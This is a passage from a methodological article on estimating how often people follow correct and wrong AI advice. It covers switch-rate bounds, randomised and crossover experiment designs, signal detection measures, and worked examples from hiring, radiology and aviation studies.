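| All 200, limits combined | 60 | 90 | 30 to 55 |
| All 200, without the split | 60 | 90 | 30 to 90 |

The upper limit on the over-reliance rate falls from 64% to 39% because very few people match the wrong advice on clear scans under either condition. That leaves little room for many people to switch toward the wrong answer while a similar number switch away from it.

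Information about the people deciding works in the same way and can also raise the lower limit. Suppose instead that experienced doctors decide 100 of the cases and new doctors decide the other 100. Deciding alone, each group would match the wrong advice in 30 cases. After seeing the advice, the experienced doctors match it in 20 cases and the new doctors in 70. The experienced doctors must have switched away from the advice in at least 10 cases, and the new doctors must have switched to it in at least 40. The over-reliance rate is therefore at least 29%, and the one-direction assumption is false, although neither could be seen from the totals for all 200 cases.

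When no first answers were recorded, the main test of the one-direction assumption (that people switch only toward the advice) is to compare aided with unaided decisions. If aided people match the advice less often than unaided people in any group the researcher defined beforehand, some of them must have switched away from it. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because switches toward the advice may offset switches away from it within each group.

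The best information for sorting cases is whatever predicts the unaided decision. If sorting produced groups in which unaided people either always or never matched the advice, the upper and lower limits would meet at the exact switch rate. But finer groups contain fewer decisions, so chance differences make people in some groups appear to move away from the advice. This raises the estimated lower limit and can make the range look narrower than it is.

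### Recommendations as instrumental variables

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, extend the response types to a system that can recommend either answer or make no recommendation. They consider whether a manager would hire the same job applicant if the system recommended hiring, recommended not hiring, or made no recommendation. This gives eight combinations, which they sort into four kinds of behaviour. The table translates these into the types used above, for a manager who would hire the applicant without a recommendation.

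| Behaviour | Response to "hire" | Response to "don't hire" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Always match | Never match |
| Comply | Always match | Switch to the advice |
| Defy | Switch away from the advice | Never match |
| Change | Switch away from the advice | Switch to the advice |

The "change" manager does the opposite of their own choice whenever any recommendation appears. This could make sense if the system made recommendations only for weak applicants, because even a recommendation to hire would then be a warning. Defying the recommendation could make sense if the system tended to recommend bad applicants, or if managers had their own reasons to work against it. McLaughlin and Spiess consider both behaviours unlikely with a sensibly designed system and assume that neither occurs. A manager's response to any case is then described by what they would decide without a recommendation and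 whether they comply with one.

The classification comes from the method of instrumental variables. An instrument changes who receives a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. If a lottery offers places on a training course, some winners will not attend and some losers will find a course elsewhere, but researchers can still learn about the compliers, the people whose attendance depends on the draw. In McLaughlin and Spiess's version, the recommendation is the instrument, the hiring decision is the treatment, and the outcome might be how well the new employee performs. People who ignore the recommendation correspond to those who would attend a course, or stay away, whatever the lottery result.

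The parallel requires that the recommendation affect the outcome only through the yes-or-no decision. This requirement fails if a doctor who sees a high risk score orders the same test she would have ordered without it, but sooner. Researchers need the requirement to estimate effects on patients or employees, but not to count switches between two answers.

McLaughlin and Spiess add two warnings that also apply to the switch rate. First, people may decide differently when an active system makes no recommendation than when they have no system at all, because the lack of a recommendation can itself be informative. Such cases are therefore a doubtful substitute for unaided decisions. Second, people's willingness to comply can depend on the system's whole pattern of recommendations, so a switch rate measured for one system may not apply to another.

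### An experiment with hypothetical hiring decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their framework in an online experiment with 1,083 participants, each of whom decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made the best possible decisions using job or personality type alone would be right 76% of the time. About 120 participants received no recommendations, and about 240 received recommendations from each of four algorithms.

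The "predictive" algorithm made the recommendations that would be most accurate if everyone followed them. The "complementary" algorithm disregarded engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway, and gave the best recommendation for everyone else. Participants were right 69.5% of the time without an algorithm, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm and 81.6% with the complementary one. With two versions that made no recommendation for some applicants, they were right 78.8% and 80.1% of the time.

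McLaughlin and Spiess do not report switch rates, but their figures are enough to calculate them for the two algorithms that always made a recommendation. The control group's hiring rates for each personality type give a0, and the aided groups' accuracy and agreement give a1. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| | Predictive | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 76% | 72% |
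| Matches with correct advice, unaided and aided | 70% and 87% | 66% and 89% |
| Switch rate for correct advice, one-direction assumption | 58% | 67% |
| Switch rate for correct advice, no assumption | 58% to 100% | 67% to 100% |
| Matches with wrong advice, unaided and aided | 30% and 59% | 21% and 37% |
| Over-reliance rate, one-direction assumption | 41% | 20% |
| Over-reliance rate, no assumption | 41% to 84% | 20% to 47% |

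The complementary algorithm was less accurate by itself but led to better decisions. Under the one-direction assumption, participants followed its wrong advice about half as often. A likely reason is that more than half of its errors were recommendations to reject engineers, and participants knew that every engineer was good.

Without the assumption, this difference in over-reliance is not certain, because the two ranges overlap between 41% and 47%. It is also hard to defend the assumption as exactly true here. Unaided participants tended to hire applicants for each job about as often as those applicants were good, which suggests that many decisions were partly random, and random decisions create some switching in both directions. The weaker assumption is enough to establish the difference. It says that people who would match the advice when deciding alone are at least as likely to match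 it after seeing it as people who would not. Under this assumption, the over-reliance rate is between 41% and 59% for the predictive algorithm and between 20% and 37% for the complementary one.

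## Experiments with an unaided control group

The calculations above require a0 and a1, the shares of unaided and aided decisions that match the advice. Researchers can estimate both by randomly assigning people to decide with or without the AI.

### Running the experiment

1. Choose the cases and establish the correct answer to each one without looking at the participants' decisions.
2. Run the AI on every case and store its advice.
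3. Randomly assign people, or individual decisions, to an aided or an unaided group. Only the aided group sees the stored advice.
4. Sort the cases by whether the stored advice was correct.
5. For each set of cases, subtract the share of unaided decisions that match the advice from the share of aided decisions that match it.

In a laboratory, both groups usually decide the same cases, so researchers can use one set of stored advice for both. In a workplace, each case usually gets only one decision, so researchers need to run the system in the background on the unaided cases and record its advice without showing it. Without that record, a researcher might compare aided decisions on the AI's errors with unaided decisions on all cases. Suppose unaided people are right 70% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the cases the AI gets wrong, because those cases are harder. If aided people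 are right on 45% of the cases the AI gets wrong, bad advice reduced accuracy by 5 points, but comparing 45% with the overall 70% would suggest a reduction of 25 points.

An experiment can assign each person to one group, so the unaided group never sees the advice. It can instead assign individual decisions, so each person decides some cases with advice and some without. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but advice on one case may affect how a person decides the next.

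The advice must be fixed before assignment so that the sorting in step 4 does not depend on who received it. This is difficult with chatbots because their replies depend on what the user types and may differ even when the same question is repeated. If careful users rephrase their questions until the chatbot corrects itself, the remaining wrong replies will mostly be to careless users. Comparing those users with the whole control group would then count mistakes they would have made anyway as effects of the chatbot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and used its most common answer to classify the AI as right or wrong.

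Step 5 compares totals, not pairs of people. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counts over-reliance as cases where reviewers with AI help followed a wrong recommendation and reviewers without it got the same point right. It found that aided reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and that the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones. But pairing different people this way can count ordinary disagreement as influence. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 45% of aided people match wrong advice, while 70% of unaided people get those cases right. Pairing people at random would count 31.5% of pairs as over-reliance, although the net effect is only 15 points. Even if the advice had no effect and 30% of each group matched it, 21% of pairs would count. Subtracting the opposite pairs, in which only the unaided person made the AI's mistake,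 removes the excess.

### Why few AI errors make the estimate imprecise

If n0 and n1 are the numbers of unaided and aided decisions, the standard error of the net effect is:

√[a0(1 − a0) ÷ n0 + a1(1 − a1) ÷ n1]

Suppose each group makes 1,000 decisions and the AI is right on 800 of them.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per group | 800 | 200 |
| Matches, unaided and aided | 70% and 85% | 30% and 45% |
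| Net effect | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 11 to 19 points | 6 to 24 points |

The over-reliance rate of 21% found earlier under the one-direction assumption would have a confidence interval from about 9% to 34%. To estimate the effect of wrong advice as precisely as that of correct advice, each group would need about 5,400 decisions, including 1,080 with wrong advice. The estimate becomes less precise as the AI becomes more accurate, because fewer decisions involve wrong advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, only 50 of 1,000 decisions involve wrong advice, the standard error rises to 9.6 points, and the experiment would usually fail to detect a 15-point effect.

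The formula also assumes that every decision is independent. If each of 20 people makes ten of the 200 decisions, and the same person's decisions are slightly correlated (0.1), the standard error rises from 4.8 to 6.6 points. The number of different AI errors matters too, because 200 decisions about the same ten errors are weak evidence of how people would respond to other errors.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

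Psychologists used unaided groups to study automated advice long before current AI systems existed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared performance on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The participants were 80 undergraduates, half of whom had the computer's help. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. The computer gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The aided students knew that the computer could fail and that their instruments were always accurate.

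When the computer gave no prompt, aided students missed 41% of events, while unaided students missed 3% of the same events. When it gave a correct prompt, aided students responded correctly to 94% of events, compared with 82% for unaided students. Across all 100 events, the aided group averaged 89 correct responses and the unaided group 84, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the harm on events without a prompt.

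Aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted the instructions. Skitka did not compare this figure with the unaided group, reasoning that people cannot make this kind of error without an automated aid. But a researcher could count how often unaided students took the same action at the same moment. They probably did so rarely. For example, the aid might wrongly report that a gauge was in the danger zone, but unaided students would see a normal reading and have little reason to act. If so, the aid caused nearly all of the aided group's errors of this kind. The published averages credit the unaided group with correct responses to all six events, but perhaps only because the scoring treated this error as impossible for them.

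### Randomising whether the advice is correct

A real AI system makes more errors on some questions than on others. An experiment that uses its actual advice therefore measures responses to correct advice on one set of questions and responses to wrong advice on another, often harder, set. Researchers can instead prepare both correct and wrong advice for every question and randomly choose which each aided participant sees, so that any difference in response comes from the advice and not from the question.

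This design also gives a more precise estimate for wrong advice from the same number of decisions. If 500 of the 1,000 aided decisions have wrong advice and 500 have correct advice, all 1,000 unaided decisions can serve as the comparison for both. With the match rates in the table, the standard error for wrong advice falls from 4.8 to 2.7 points, while the standard error for correct advice rises only from 2.1 to 2.2. But participants may learn to distrust an aid that is wrong half the time, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

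In three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used hidden instructions to control whether a chatbot was accurate. Participants answered problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people to give a quick but wrong answer. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was accurate and lowered it by 15 when it was faulty, compared with a group that had no chatbot. In the later experiments, time pressure and payment combined with feedback changed how well people did alone, but faulty answers still reduced accuracy.

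A chatbot can correct only the errors people would make alone, so the larger gain does not mean that people accepted correct answers more readily than wrong ones. For example, if 60% of unaided answers had been wrong, the net gain would equal 42% of the wrong answers and the net loss 38% of the right ones. Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of trials but not all, so the 15-point loss probably understates the effect of reading a faulty answer.

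Experiments that use the AI's own errors have found less consistent harm. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Aided accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than unaided accuracy on the 46 questions the AI got right and 5.3 points higher on the 76 it got wrong, though chance could explain the second difference. Showing two answers may have prevented a drop in accuracy, since the second could be right when the first was wrong.

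*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern in fact-checking, again on examples where the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct and had no detectable effect when the verdict was wrong. According to the paper, the search results and evidence may be useful even when the verdict is wrong, so sorting cases by the verdict alone can count helpful material as bad advice.

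In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, wrong AI suggestions clearly led to more mistakes. People who saw these suggestions, in any format, did worse on the same questions than people without AI. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and participants recruited online were wrong on 75.5%. These percentages measure over-reliance only in the traditional sense, which counts wrong answers whether or not the advice caused them. The study reports the same measure for the control group, which saw no advice.

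### Separating sensitivity from the decision threshold

Advice can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Signal detection theory describes this by assuming that a person making a yes-or-no decision answers "yes" when the strength of the evidence passes their threshold. The evidence tends to be stronger when the correct answer is "yes", but some "no" cases have stronger evidence than some "yes" cases.

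Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence they require. Both depend on the hit rate H, the share of true "yes" cases they accept, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of true "no" cases they accept:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the person leans towards "no", and a negative c means they lean towards "yes".

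Suppose two groups each judge 200 word puzzles, half of which contain a theme. The group without AI finds 70 of the themes and reports 10 that are not there. The group with AI finds 90 and reports 30 that are not there. Both groups are right 80% of the time and have a d′ of 1.81, but c is 0.38 without AI and −0.38 with it. Accuracy alone would not show that the aided group finds more themes and makes more false reports.

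Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with puzzles of this kind in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They randomly assigned participants to a control group without AI or to one of four forms of assistance, and analysed data from 290 people. Each participant judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, in ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. The researchers prepared the outputs used in the assistance in advance with GPT-4 and set them to be right 70% of the time.

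| Assistance | Criterion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but all three groups that received recommendations required less evidence to report a theme. If the criterion fell by 0.34 for the unaided people in the puzzle example, their hit rate would rise from 70% to 81% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 17%. Their accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak support for Benk and Miller's claim that performance was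 identical.

Their term "hidden bias" also suggests that the change was harmful. The model's baseline criterion was 1.16, which is strongly cautious, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. Whether that is good depends on how common themes are and whether a false report is worse than a missed one. A false report might be much worse in a criminal investigation, where it could mean accusing an innocent person.

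Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. The participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about professionals. A similar average criterion also does not show that recommendations moved more and less knowledgeable people by the same amount.

A shift in the criterion does not measure reliance, because signal detection sorts cases by the correct answer, while the over-reliance rate requires sorting them by whether the advice was wrong. Benk and Miller used the same stored outputs in every condition, so they could have sorted the cases both ways, but they report only overall accuracy, sensitivity and the criterion.

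### What average accuracy leaves out

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

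The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers with 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the average benefit may be overstated. The researchers checked the automated work on only 30 papers at each stage.

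The 2024 review suggests that people who are less accurate than the AI are also worse at judging when to trust it. Average accuracy is not enough to test this explanation. In one experiment the review describes, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. The 14-point gain could come from 14 corrected errors per 100 decisions and no induced errors, or from 30 corrected and 16 induced.

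*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that, in the few that gave participants feedback, people working with AI tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone. The feedback may have taught participants when to trust the AI, or it may have made them better at the task, and either could have raised average performance.

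Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of the experiments in the 2024 review report a single measure of overall accuracy, and for their 2026 analysis they collected only the average and spread of performance in each condition. Neither review can separate the errors that AI advice corrected from those it induced. Where both groups decided the same cases, the original researchers could often estimate the net effects of correct and wrong advice without new data, by reporting each group's accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

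## Comparing each person with and without advice

Instead of comparing two groups, researchers can have every person decide both with and without advice, which they call a crossover.

A crossover study can compare each person with and without advice in two ways. In a split-case crossover, each person judges some cases with the advice and different cases without it, as in the experiments described earlier that assign individual decisions at random. This holds the person constant but not the case, and the result is again a pair of totals, a0 and a1. In a repeat-reading crossover, each person judges every case twice, once with the advice and once without, with a gap between the sessions (the washout period) so that they can forget their first answer. This holds both the person and the case constant, and it produces two decisions on each case that look like D(0) and D(1).

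Medical researchers often combine the two. In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* (2024), readers judged 340 sets of X-rays, half with AI output and half without. At least four weeks later, they read all 340 again with the halves swapped. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (2024) used the same arrangement with a one-month gap between sessions. The first session is itself a split-case crossover, so researchers can check the full result against one that memory of the cases could not have affected.

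### Order, practice and memory

People may do better in a second session because they have practiced, or worse because they are tired of the task. If everyone reads without advice first, any benefit of practice will look like a benefit of the advice. Studies usually address this by having half the readers start with the advice and half without it. *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* (2021), which tested an image-processing technique and not AI advice, randomly divided 18 observers into two groups with opposite orders, left more than 30 days between sessions, shuffled the cases for each observer and gave everyone ten practice cases beforehand.

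Many researchers take fewer precautions. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) examined 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the results. In 15 of them, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), all three radiologists read 180 cases with simulated AI marks, then read them again without the marks at least two weeks later. Practice would favour the unaided readings, and some radiologists may have remembered where the marks were. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms unaided first and saw their own earlier answers when they returned four weeks later. This is a two-stage design with a long pause, and the researchers describe it as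 a study of reassessment.

There is no agreed length for a washout. The median in Haygood and colleagues' review was 14 days, and washouts in imaging studies from 2026 range from one week in *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* to more than six months in *Bringing light to the reading room*. Haygood and colleagues cite research in which 50 days was enough to eliminate conscious memory of the images. Shorter gaps are riskier. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists saw a second set of chest X-rays a median of 35 hours after the first. They said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before, but also 20% of those they had not. The repeat patients were shown in new follow-up X-rays rather than the original images, so recognition of identical images might be higher.

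Balancing the order cancels the average effect of practice, but not the effect of remembered answers. Suppose advice raises agreement from 30% to 45%, and readers remember and repeat 20% of their first answers. Some second readings without advice will repeat answers that the advice influenced, and some second readings with advice will repeat unaided answers. The measured effect shrinks from 15 points to 12, even with perfect balance. A washout also cannot remove any lasting effect of the advice on a person's unaided skill.

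### People contradict themselves without advice

The same person can decide the same case differently on different occasions. In a repeat-reading crossover, a changed answer may therefore come from the advice or from deciding the case a second time, even if the person has forgotten it.

Suppose readers judge 2,000 cases without advice, and their answers match the system's stored advice in 60% of them. Several weeks later, they judge a random half of the cases again without advice and the other half with it.

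| First reading | Second reading | Repeated without advice | Repeated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the advice | Matches | 80 | 140 |
| Differs from the advice | Differs | 320 | 260 |
| Matches the advice | Matches | 520 | 540 |
| Matches the advice | Differs | 80 | 60 |
| All cases | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the first reading differed from the advice, the second matches it 35% of the time if readers see the advice and 20% of the time if they don't. Seeing the advice therefore raises the match rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 21 points for 400 such readings in each condition. A researcher with only the cases where readers saw the advice might mistakenly conclude that it changed 35% of these decisions.

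In the last row, 60 readings moved away from the advice after readers saw it, but 80 moved away when readers saw no advice. The advice therefore seems to have kept some people from abandoning an answer that matched it. Without the unaided repeat, this row would also be misleading, because the 60 readings would look like evidence against the one-direction assumption.

The net effect does not need this correction. Total agreement is 600 cases without advice and 680 with it, and random changes cancel in these totals because they are equally common in both directions. They distort results only when researchers select cases by the first answer, because some of the selected answers are ones the reader would not usually give. Statisticians call the resulting shift back toward the reader's usual answers regression to the mean.

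The switch rate also differs from the 15 points. Of the 400 readings that first differed, 320 would still have differed on the second occasion without advice. Under the one-direction assumption, the advice changed 60 of those 320, or 19%. Without the assumption, it could have changed as many as 140, or 44%. The unaided repeat does not provide enough information to determine which figure is right.

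Researchers need to make the correction separately for correct and wrong advice. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time and change 16% of their answers on a second look, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. They correct 8 of every 30 wrong answers (27%) and change 8 of every 70 right answers to wrong ones (11%). If they ignore the AI, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, a crossover without an unaided repeat would show apparent switch rates of 27% for correct advice and 11% for wrong advice. The readers would seem good at telling correct advice from wrong advice, although they never used either.

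Two-stage experiments can have the same problem, as with the knee MRI readers described earlier. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had participants make 50 predictions and measured reliance partly by the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which they changed their first answer to match the AI's. This share includes any changes that a second look alone would have produced. Such changes are probably rarer than in a crossover, because people give the second answer while they still remember the first.

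In the fracture and lung-screening experiments, readers judged each case only once in each condition, so the researchers could not make the correction. Some studies do collect suitable data. *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (2025) measured how well readers agreed with themselves and with each other under both standard and AI-assisted scoring.

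Researchers can estimate the net effect of wrong advice without a second unaided reading if they select cases by the AI's errors and not by the reader's first answer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had false AI findings. The three least experienced readers rated these findings as certainly not an aneurysm 19 times out of 30 when they worked alone, but only 7 times out of 30 when they saw the AI's output. The number fell from 18 to 14 for readers with intermediate experience and stayed at 19 for the most experienced.

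Random contradictions should mostly cancel in these totals, so the large drop among inexperienced readers is good evidence of a harmful effect, though it comes from only three people. Kim and colleagues also report that most ratings that rose with AI were at the lowest level without it. This is weaker evidence of influence, because a rating at the bottom of the scale can only stay the same or rise.

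### Separating the person, the case and noise

A mixed model is a regression that estimates how much people and cases vary, as well as the average effect of the advice. A simple version for a crossover is:

log-odds of matching the advice = α + β × advice + γ × session + person + case + pair + advice × (person's response + case's response)

The variable "advice" is 1 if the person saw the advice and 0 otherwise, so β is the average effect of seeing it, and γ captures practice or fatigue in the second session. The person and case terms allow matches with the advice to be more common for some people and some cases than for others. The pair term allows for a person having a settled view of a particular case, such as a radiologist who always reads a certain shadow as harmless. The last terms allow the advice to affect some people and cases more than others. Noise is the variation that remains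 when the same person judges the same case again under the same condition.

Repeated unaided readings are what separate a settled view from noise. Let p be a person's chance of matching the advice on a given case when working alone. Among first readings that differ from the advice, the share that match it on a second unaided reading is:

average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p)

In the example, the average of p is 60%. If p were 60% for every person and case, 60% of the differing answers would match on the second reading, and if p were always either 0 or 1, none would. A single unaided reading of each case would give the same 60% either way. The observed 20% is between 0% and 60%, so many of the disagreements were firm but some were not.

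The model also helps researchers judge whether differences between readers are real. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), five doctors read 250 brain scans twice, with a four-week washout. On average, AI raised the share of strokes they detected from 75% to 91% and lowered the share of stroke-free scans they judged correctly from 89% to 84%. On the stroke-free scans, one reader's accuracy fell from 73% to 59%, while another's rose from 89% to 91%. A mixed model would move these individual estimates towards the average, especially where data are sparse. Jeong and colleagues used a related technique, the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which accounts for variation among both readers and cases when estimating the uncertainty of the average effect.

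The AI wrongly marked a stroke on only half of the 80 stroke-free scans, so the drop in accuracy on these scans combines responses to correct and wrong advice. If all the additional false alarms occurred on the 40 wrongly marked scans, the wrong advice lowered readers' accuracy on them by about 10 points, twice the drop across all 80.

### Mammography software that helped some readers and hindered others

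An average effect near zero can hide benefits for some people and harm to others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for this pattern in a crossover study that Taylor and colleagues published in 2004. Fifty professionals, 30 of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without software that marked suspicious regions. The order of sessions was randomized for each reader. The software was much older than current AI systems. Taylor and colleagues had found no significant effect on accuracy.

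Povyakalo and colleagues call a reader's decision about a cancer patient "aided" if the reader recalled her for further tests only with the software, and "hindered" if the reader recalled her only without it. Both kinds include some decisions in which readers merely contradicted themselves, so researchers cannot tell from the labels what caused any particular decision. The share of decisions aided minus the share hindered is still the net effect, and researchers can estimate it separately for different readers and cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues did this with regression models based on each cancer's difficulty and each reader's skill. They measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without the software, and skill as the share of cancers a reader recalled without the software minus the share of healthy patients the reader recalled.

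| Share of cancers detected | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 82% | 27% |
| 44 less skilled readers, without the software | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers, without the software | 92% | 40% |

With the software, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the original experiment found no average effect because the benefits and harms cancelled out. The software missed most of the difficult cancers, so a plausible explanation for the harm is that skilled readers took unmarked regions to be safe.

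Regression to the mean could also produce much of this drop. The researchers identified the six most skilled readers from the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones, so some of the six may have scored above their usual level by chance. Without the software, the six detected 40% of the difficult cancers, while all 50 readers averaged about 31%. If that gap were entirely luck, the six would have fallen by about 10 points on a second unaided reading, and the software would account for only about 5 of the 14.5 points.

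Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely because skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers detected (p = 0.08). That makes a large effect of luck less likely, but a second unaided reading would be a much better test. They also chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the estimated effects changed, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. When they divided the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, neither group showed a significant effect. The analysis is therefore a good reason to look for opposite effects on different readers, but only weak evidence that software harms the most skilled. In Kim and colleagues' more recent experiment, the least experienced readers were the ones misled by wrong output, although the errors were false marks, not missing ones.

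### Withholding advice at random

Researchers can also collect unaided decisions during ordinary use by having the AI system withhold its advice on randomly chosen cases. This amounts to a split-case crossover, but people who know that advice is sometimes missing may treat it differently when it appears.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the October 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, tested this in a two-stage design with 455 participants, who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group always received advice. For the other group, the system withheld advice on two randomly chosen tasks between the third and the sixth, and showed "No advice available" between the first and final answers instead. Both groups received advice on the last two tasks.

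On those last tasks, participants who rated their own financial skills highly (the top 30%) switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice and 38% of the time if it had not. For the other participants, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that chance could explain. Before the first task without advice, the self-rated experts in both groups had accepted advice at similar rates. The rates then diverged, mainly because acceptance fell among the experts who always received advice.

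Withholding some advice therefore changed the decisions people made when they did receive advice, and a researcher would compare those decisions with the unaided ones. The missing advice may not have been the only cause. Participants were told that the system advised only when its input would be highly valuable, although it withheld advice at random. The always-advised group also received two recommendations to choose a different but equally good option where the other group received nothing. Researchers who want a cleaner baseline could tell participants that advice is withheld at random, and keep a group that always receives advice to check whether withholding it affects behaviour.

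The withheld tasks also provide a rough check on self-contradiction in two-stage experiments, because participants answered them a second time without seeing any advice. Across tasks three to six, accuracy rose from 72% to 91% between the first and final answers in the group that always received advice, and from 73% to 83% in the group that received advice on only half of those tasks. The second group gained about half as much, so second answers without advice were probably no more accurate on average than first answers. The screen showed the first choice already selected, which may have discouraged changes, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. People may contradict themselves much more often when they return to a case after several weeks.

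Every recommendation in the experiment was for one of two good options, so the experiment provides no evidence about over-reliance. To measure over-reliance, researchers would also need the system to give wrong advice on some tasks and withhold it on others, while silently recording what it withheld.

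## How using the AI changes the unaided baseline

People who have worked with an AI system for months may make different unaided decisions from people who have never used it. They may be out of practice, may have learned from the system's correct answers, or may have adopted its mistakes, as users of the biased dengue tool seem to have done. Researchers who treat these unaided decisions as D(0) are comparing advised decisions with a baseline that earlier advice has already changed.

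In the earlier example, people match wrong advice in 30% of cases without the system and 45% with it. Suppose that after months of use they would match it in 40% of cases even with the system switched off, because they have learned to make some of the same mistakes. With the system on, they match wrong advice 15 points more often than people who have never used it, but only 5 points more often than they would unaided. Using their own unaided decisions as the baseline lowers the over-reliance rate under the one-direction assumption from 21% to 8%. A hospital needs the comparison with people who have never used the system to decide whether to adopt it, and the comparison with users deciding alone to predict what would happen during a day's outage.

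Researchers often measure the users' baseline unintentionally, because they show a person advice on some cases and withhold it on others. The treatment of one case can then affect the person's decision on another, which statisticians call interference.

### Four effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) considers people who make a long series of decisions. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome at one point in the series, such as the share of correct decisions. "Past" is whether people had advice on all earlier cases or on none, and "now" is whether they have it on the current case. The accuracies below are invented.

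| Advice on earlier cases | Advice on this case | Notation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | Y(never, no) | 70% |
| Never | Yes | Y(never, yes) | 79% |
| Always | Yes | Y(always, yes) | 76% |
| Always | No | Y(always, no) | 66% |

The four effects are differences between these rows:

Global effect = Y(always, yes) − Y(never, no) = +6 points

Immediate effect = Y(never, yes) − Y(never, no) = +9 points

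Habituation effect = Y(always, yes) − Y(never, yes) = −3 points

Skilling effect = Y(always, no) − Y(never, no) = −4 points

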